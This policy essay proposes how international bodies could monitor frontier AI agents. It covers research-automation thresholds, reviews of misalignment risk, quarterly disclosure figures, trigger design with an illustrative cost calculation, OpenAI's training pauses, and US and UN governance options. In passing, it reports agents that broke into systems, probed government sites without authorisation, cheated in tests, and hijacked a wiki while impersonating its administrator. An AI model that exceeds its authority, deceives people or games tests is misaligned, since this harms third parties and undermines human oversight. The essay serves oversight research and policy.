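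The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. If discoveries came only 1.4 times as fast, researchers' labour would need to speed up only twofold. Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but the company says this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year therefore deserves less weight than METR's estimate that progress has already sped up.

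Automation could also leave fewer people checking the work. IFP warns that models could improve faster than a company's methods for controlling them, and that a widening gap between internal and public models could concentrate power in the company that owns them.

Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for this risk. According to Cotra, the company meets it when its progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly explains the increase. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, thinks the threshold seems to have been crossed. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.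 An uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to show whether progress has reached twice the earlier rate, so a threshold of this kind should specify who decides whether it has been met and how sure they must be before acting.

### When low risk depends on limited ability

METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

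This kind of reassurance weakens as agents improve. In its own argument, Anthropic describes catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". According to METR's publications, outside testers found gaps in a developer's monitoring of its own agents.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. They completed it under older terms that let the company veto publication, although Anthropic removed nothing and they did not change their conclusions. Examples missing from the public report made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. An international body that quotes the "low risk" verdict should therefore include the reason and the date, and treat the verdict and the reason as out of date when a much more capable model goes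 into internal use.

### The case for secrecy

Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. This concern is reasonable, because if a report explained exactly how Anthropic had doubled its pace, rivals could copy the method and the whole industry might speed up. Outside evaluators also create a security risk. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of an access key for public models, though it believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive.

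These are good reasons to limit what the public sees, but much weaker reasons to keep the evidence from every outside authority. Bank supervisors, for example, read confidential accounts without publishing them. Companies also have an interest in hiding evidence that would embarrass them or invite regulation. Readers cannot tell which motive explains a given redaction, so they have to rely on the company's or the evaluator's explanation.

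As with incident reports, a government institute could hold the full version. OpenAI has already accepted part of this arrangement by letting Transluce send its full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee is independent of OpenAI's management but belongs to the organisation under review. Mowshowitz goes further and wants Congress to subpoena METR's full report.

### What an international body could use

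An international body does not need training methods or source code. It could ask each developer for a few summary figures every quarter:

- the number of months between a model's first internal use and its release
- how far the best internal model is ahead of the best public one, as a range
- an outside evaluator's estimate of how much AI speeds up research, with its uncertainty
- the share of internal agent runs that monitoring covers
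- the number of requests for access that the company declined

Reporting ranges would protect most commercial secrets. A company could say that its internal models are "three to six months" ahead of its public ones without revealing what the internal models do or how staff trained them. The body could then correct its estimate of what the most advanced agents can do. If public agents can complete 40-hour tasks and internal agents are four months ahead, the body should plan for internal agents that can complete tasks of about 80 hours.

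The figures will be comparable only if evaluators ask every company the same questions. METR's pilot with four developers is the best starting point because METR examined all of them during the same month, without waiting for a release. The International Network could standardize the pilot's questions and add one on research automation. Companies could still refuse to answer, but readers would notice a blank next to a company's name more easily than an omission from a report the company designed itself.

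Institutes also need a protected way to exchange what they learn. If the British and Japanese institutes each saw signs of the same monitoring failure at different companies, confidentiality agreements could stop them from telling each other. Standard agreements could allow institutes to share safety findings without revealing model weights, training methods or customers' data. IFP recommends that countries with national institutes work together on guidelines for automated research and the technical capacity to verify what developers do. The UN Scientific Panel could receive the combined findings without seeing the underlying documents.

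Whistleblower channels are needed to reveal what evaluators cannot see. OpenAI employees who have not been approved in advance cannot speak freely to Apollo's team without the company's involvement, even if they know of a test the team has missed. An international office that takes confidential incident reports could also pass such tips to evaluators, and hear from staff who think their company has misled its evaluators or redacted something for the wrong reason.

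The closest legal model for regular outside scrutiny is Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The main weakness of the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI is that the company can end them, and a legal duty removes that weakness.

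Annual audits are still too infrequent to keep pace with AI agents, so quarterly figures would be needed between them. Monitors would also learn little more about the frontier from an audit if it left out internal models or if the public got only a statement that the company had passed. International bodies have until 2028 to propose a common set of audit questions, and Illinois would be a good place to try them first.

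## Turn observations into decisions

When a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, no rule required them to pause, and they let the evaluation continue. A quarterly review or an audit can fail in the same way if nobody has decided beforehand how to respond to a bad result. A trigger is an observation that, by prior agreement, sets off a stated response.

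### The four parts of a trigger

A complete trigger has an indicator, a threshold, a response, and someone who must decide by a set time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one with all four. The indicator is the output of a system that monitors agents' actions and reasoning. The threshold is a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and the response is to pause the activity. The safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to decide, and they must pause unless they can show that the alert is false. OpenAI also aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of the monitor's first finding, so the whole process should take about an hour.

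Developers' safety frameworks contain looser if-then commitments. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains that developers name in advance the capabilities they would consider intolerable without safeguards. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy points out that if-then commitments suit people with very different expectations of AI. Someone who expects slow progress loses little by agreeing to a response they never expect to use.

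The commitments also depend on accurate tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that limited internal use of a long-running model had revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. A trigger tied to those tests would not have gone off. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. A monitoring body should therefore have one trigger for surprises, such as any serious failure that existing tests did not catch.

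### A worked example

Suppose a national institute wants early warning that agents are behaving worse while people supervise them less. Each quarter, it runs each of 100 propensity scenarios 30 times and records how often one company's agents misbehave. The company reports how many irreversible actions its agents take each month without human approval. The institute multiplies the misbehavior rate by the number of unapproved actions.

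| | Last quarter | This quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour rate in tests | 2% | 4% | 2 times |
| Irreversible actions a month without approval | 200,000 | 500,000 | 2.5 times |
| Rate multiplied by actions | 4,000 | 20,000 | 5 times |

The threshold is a threefold rise in the product within a quarter. A twofold threshold would be too low, because growth in use alone could reach it. Weekly users of OpenAI's Codex more than doubled per quarter in the first half of 2026. Neither change in the table reaches threefold alone, but together they easily exceed it. The product is an index of exposure and does not predict incidents.

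| Day | What happens | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The index passes the threshold | The institute that ran the tests |
| 1 | The institute tells the company, asks it to keep its logs, and asks a second institute for a check | The same institute |
| 7 | The second institute reports results from new scenarios, and the company confirms or corrects its usage figures | The second institute and the company |
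| 8 | The head of the first institute confirms or rejects the signal, with written reasons | One named official |
| 9 | Other governments receive a notice, and the company receives a request to restore human approval for irreversible actions | National contact points |
| 23 | The company reports what it found and changed, and the institute ends or extends the response | The first institute and the company |

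If the official has not decided by the end of day 8, the notice should go out anyway, marked unconfirmed. It should also state what would end the response, such as the misbehaviour rate falling back below 2.5% on new scenarios.

The weak point is day 9, because most institutes can only ask a company to restore approvals and, if it refuses, publish the refusal. The EU AI Office could go further if the AI Act covers the underlying model, but its formal steps would probably take longer than two weeks.

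### What a false alarm and a missed alarm cost

In this example, restoring approvals for two weeks would require people to make about 230,000 decisions. At one minute per decision and €40 an hour, that would cost about €155,000. The second institute's 3,000 test runs, at €5 each, would add €15,000, so a false alarm would cost about €170,000.

To estimate the cost of the missed alarm, suppose that one unapproved action in a thousand arises in a situation as tempting as the tests. The agents would then take about 20 harmful actions a month, up from four. The 48 extra harmful actions over the three months until the next review would cost €480,000, at €10,000 each. If the response would have prevented all of them, acting is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 170,000 / 480,000, or about 35%.

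A single test may not give that level of confidence. Suppose institutes make 80 such checks a year and agents have actually got worse in two of them. A test that catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others will raise an average of 5.5 alarms, of which 1.6, or 29%, will be real. If a second, independent test of the same quality must also flag a case before it counts, 87% of alarms will be real, but 36% of real cases will be missed instead of 20%.

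This is why the timetable puts the cheap steps on day 1 and the expensive ones after the check. The order should change when one mistake could be very costly. If one of the 48 harmful actions did €5 million of damage, acting would be worthwhile at a probability of about 3%, and the institute should ask for approvals on day 1. All these figures are invented, but a body that sets a trigger has to make similar estimates, and it should publish them so that others can object.

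False alarms cost money, and after several of them, officials may stop reading the notices. The institute should therefore publish how many of its past alarms turned out to be real.

### A calendar for the work

Agents improve so quickly that they should be reviewed roughly every quarter or more often, and incidents need attention as they happen. No existing body could manage this whole schedule.

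| Task | Timing | Who could do it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive incident reports | Continuously | OECD for the register, national contact points for urgent warnings | Power to demand reports, staff at all hours, and China's membership of the OECD |
| Review capabilities | Every quarter | International Network | A test kept ready for use, access to unreleased models, and China's membership |
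| Review how people use agents | Every quarter | EU AI Office | Staff, and a mandate to collect data for purposes other than enforcing the AI Act |
| Brief governments on a serious event | Within 30 days | UN Scientific Panel | Guaranteed access to evidence, and research staff |
| Review the triggers | Every year | Governments at the UN Global Dialogue, advised by national institutes | Power to adopt thresholds, and more than two days of meetings |

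The UN Scientific Panel took 62 days to produce its first brief, and producing one in 30 would be hard without help. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, governments limited UN staff to administrative and logistical support, so the substantive work falls to the Panel's 40 experts. The governments wanted to protect the Panel from UN agencies that compete for mandates and shrinking donations. But researchers seconded from several countries could draft briefs under the experts' control without giving any UN agency a say in the findings.

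The Panel is also not allowed to prescribe policy. It could report that an indicator has passed a threshold, but governments would have to choose the threshold and the response beforehand. This division makes sense because how much risk to accept is a political choice.

A yearly review of the triggers will sometimes be too late. OpenAI has published a measure of how well 13 of its models predict text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that this measure has improved about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. The body therefore also needs a trigger for early reviews. For example, if the estimated doubling time of time horizons falls below three months in two successive reviews, the body should review every threshold within six weeks.

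### What OpenAI's pauses showed

OpenAI has twice stopped some of its most advanced training. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, citing the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in the company's framework. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had come at "great cost and delays to frontier research".

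Anthropic replied that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Anthropic has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing, which makes its reply less convincing.

In September, OpenAI disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation. It paused training of its most advanced models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was the second such pause in three months. OpenAI says the pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. On 28 September, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*,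 reports that the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

The pauses show that a leading company can stop expensive work within days and resume it. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's December tests, so the delay may have helped, though nobody has separated its effect from that of other changes. But the pauses were incomplete as triggers, because OpenAI chose the indicators, judged the results and decided when to restart. In September, its only public condition for restarting was that it be confident in its additional safeguards, and an outside body could not have checked whether that condition was met.

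A company that pauses alone also risks falling behind. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, although agreeing on one could be difficult, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

### Calls to pace the frontier

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They claimed that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to address those risks. IFP found empirical support for the first claim but considered the other two hard to measure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since called for developers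 to coordinate on pacing.

"Pacing" can mean anything from a short delay to a permanent ban, but IFP defines it more narrowly, in a way that fits the four parts of a trigger fairly well. Governments and companies would identify the automated research activities that pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that passed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power to safety research, society's defences or wider use of existing AI. Progress could still be much faster than it is today. IFP leaves the thresholds to CAISI, which would need evidence that companies mostly keep private.

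In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) suggests perplexity as a concrete indicator. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better, and developers usually track its logarithm, called loss. Pachocki, quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, expects new transformative capabilities when loss falls to about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know which ones. Developers would agree not to pass a common limit until they had reached a milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading models' written reasoning.

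Loss is attractive as a measure because it can be a warning sign of abilities that nobody has thought to test, but a limit based on it would leave little time to react. Cotra and colleagues estimate that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. At the new rate, a model would cross Pachocki's window in less than seven weeks, compared with 11 months at the old rate.

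The measure also isn't comparable between companies yet. Models read text in tokens, and Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 700, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.54. The second model would seem far past the limit. OpenAI's figures were also measured on its own code, which others cannot use. Developers could fix both problems by measuring loss per character on a shared text.

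In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's loss curve, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, so a developer could make an agent much more capable, or much more likely to cheat, without changing its loss.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests three other indicators: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how a company divides its computing power. Of these, oversight relates most directly to the risks agents pose. A common limit should probably combine a measure of oversight with loss, so that a company could train a stronger model only if it also supervised its agents more closely.

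### Three proposals in the US Congress

Eleven AI bills passed committee in the US Congress in summer 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Three newer proposals would go further than any before them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

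| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules before release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval for advanced models | Government safety standards, for internal use as well as release |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Limits on the growth of capabilities | No | No | CAISI could require them |

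The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but the Act's biggest weakness is that most other measures would start only after 18 months. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would grow about 23-fold in that period.

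Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Any of these bills would matter abroad, because for most leading systems, an American power to block a model is the nearest thing to a worldwide power. But unless Congress wrote such a duty into the law, a regulator in Washington would not have to act when the harm fell mainly on another country.

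### China and verification

The United States could lose its lead if a limit binds only American companies. IFP estimates that Chinese models and models with downloadable weights are about eight months behind the frontier, which is two doublings at the planning figure. An eight-month pause in the United States alone could therefore eliminate the lead.

IFP recommends using the Trump administration's September 2026 dialogue with China on AI risk to develop joint guidelines for rapid growth in capabilities and to discuss how each side could check the other. American and Chinese companies set a small precedent when they signed voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024.

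Inspectors would mostly monitor data centres, because advanced training needs many chips. They could infer what kind of work the chips are doing from metered power use. They could also rerun a random sample of jobs to check them against what the operator declared. If 1% of jobs broke the agreement, a sample of 300 would include at least one about 95% of the time. Neither method works on undeclared data centres, so IFP also wants intelligence agencies to look for them.

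The verification technology is not ready. IFP says barely 50 people in the world work on it, even on optimistic measures. It proposes a consortium of government and industry, prizes for teams that cheat on mock agreements without being caught, and a pilot data centre that outsiders can verify. It warns that without such tools, a reliable agreement would require inspecting data centres on a large scale or closing them.

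IFP's plan also calls for tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment and more spying on Chinese AI companies, which could make agreement harder. IFP argues that a longer lead would give the United States more time and leverage, but China could equally conclude that a pause would lock in its disadvantage. The Soviet Union and the United States verified arms agreements while competing, but each already had the weapons it was agreeing to limit.

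### Should governments limit the pace?

Supporters of binding limits have a strong argument: in 2026, companies set their own rules and their agents still broke into other people's systems. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked the Senate for mandatory standards and independent audits, because companies choose what to disclose when transparency is voluntary. A law would also keep cautious companies from falling behind reckless ones.

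The strongest objection to limits is that they could concentrate power. An agency that decides which models may exist could favour the companies it knows best, and established companies can afford compliance more easily than new ones. IFP lists this danger among its criteria for good policy. Yet leaving companies alone could also concentrate power, if one automated its research and kept the best models for itself. Limits would also delay benefits such as new medicines. A narrow trigger that governments must renew every few months would reduce these problems, because it would restrict only the activity that passed the threshold.

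Adaptive soft law, meaning guidance and voluntary standards that experts update often, avoids writing a poor threshold into statute. OpenAI argues for starting with agreed safeguards, learning from experience and strengthening the rules as capabilities grow. But soft law depends on companies that disagree about what the evidence requires, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in August. OpenAI now wants governments to intervene to support collective action by developers. Soft law therefore works best for updating indicators and test methods, combined with a legal duty to respond to the results.

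Others would rely on liability and ordinary security, without special rules for agents. This approach can start now, needs no forecast of AI progress, and puts responsibility on the people who chose an agent's permissions. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) also argues that calling agents "rogue" obscures important issues. But victims can sue only if they know what happened. Techdirt says that OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki, used it as a message board, and impersonated its administrator, and that OpenAI seems to have known for months before the case became public. Damages also cannot undo a catastrophe, and a company may be unable to pay them. Liability is therefore useful alongside triggers but a poor replacement for them.

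### Can the UN lead?

*Global Guardrails for Agentic AI* (Patrick, Singer and Velasco, 2026) gives two reasons for doubt: the United States and China are competing to dominate AI, and most of the ability to build it belongs to competing private companies. The United States also voted against the members of the UN Scientific Panel.

European leaders see an opportunity after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that working with Congress offers a chance to discuss global governance, though it will take time, and the EU is raising the subject in the G7, the G20 and the UN. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the Financial Times's report and an open letter urging the EU to back an international Technology Stability Board, which Canada has proposed. A treaty would still need the US president's support, and China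 would have to see some benefit in it.

A deal among a few powerful countries would be quicker and could cover nearly all the companies that train the most advanced models, but it would leave out most of the people those models affect. Developing countries asked for governments to have more influence over the UN Panel and the choice of its experts, and richer countries opposed any channel for that influence. IFP's plan would have countries with national institutes set best practices first and bring in wider groups afterwards. Kenya is the only African member of the International Network, so under this plan most African countries would be brought in only after others had set the practices.

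The UN is better placed to spread warnings than to set limits on training, which need the consent of the few states where companies train frontier models. A hijacked payment agent can empty accounts in any country, so every government should receive the day 9 notice at the same time, whether or not it has its own institute. Poorer countries would also need money and technical help to act on the notice, since a central bank can do little with a warning if nobody there can check how agents reach its payment system.
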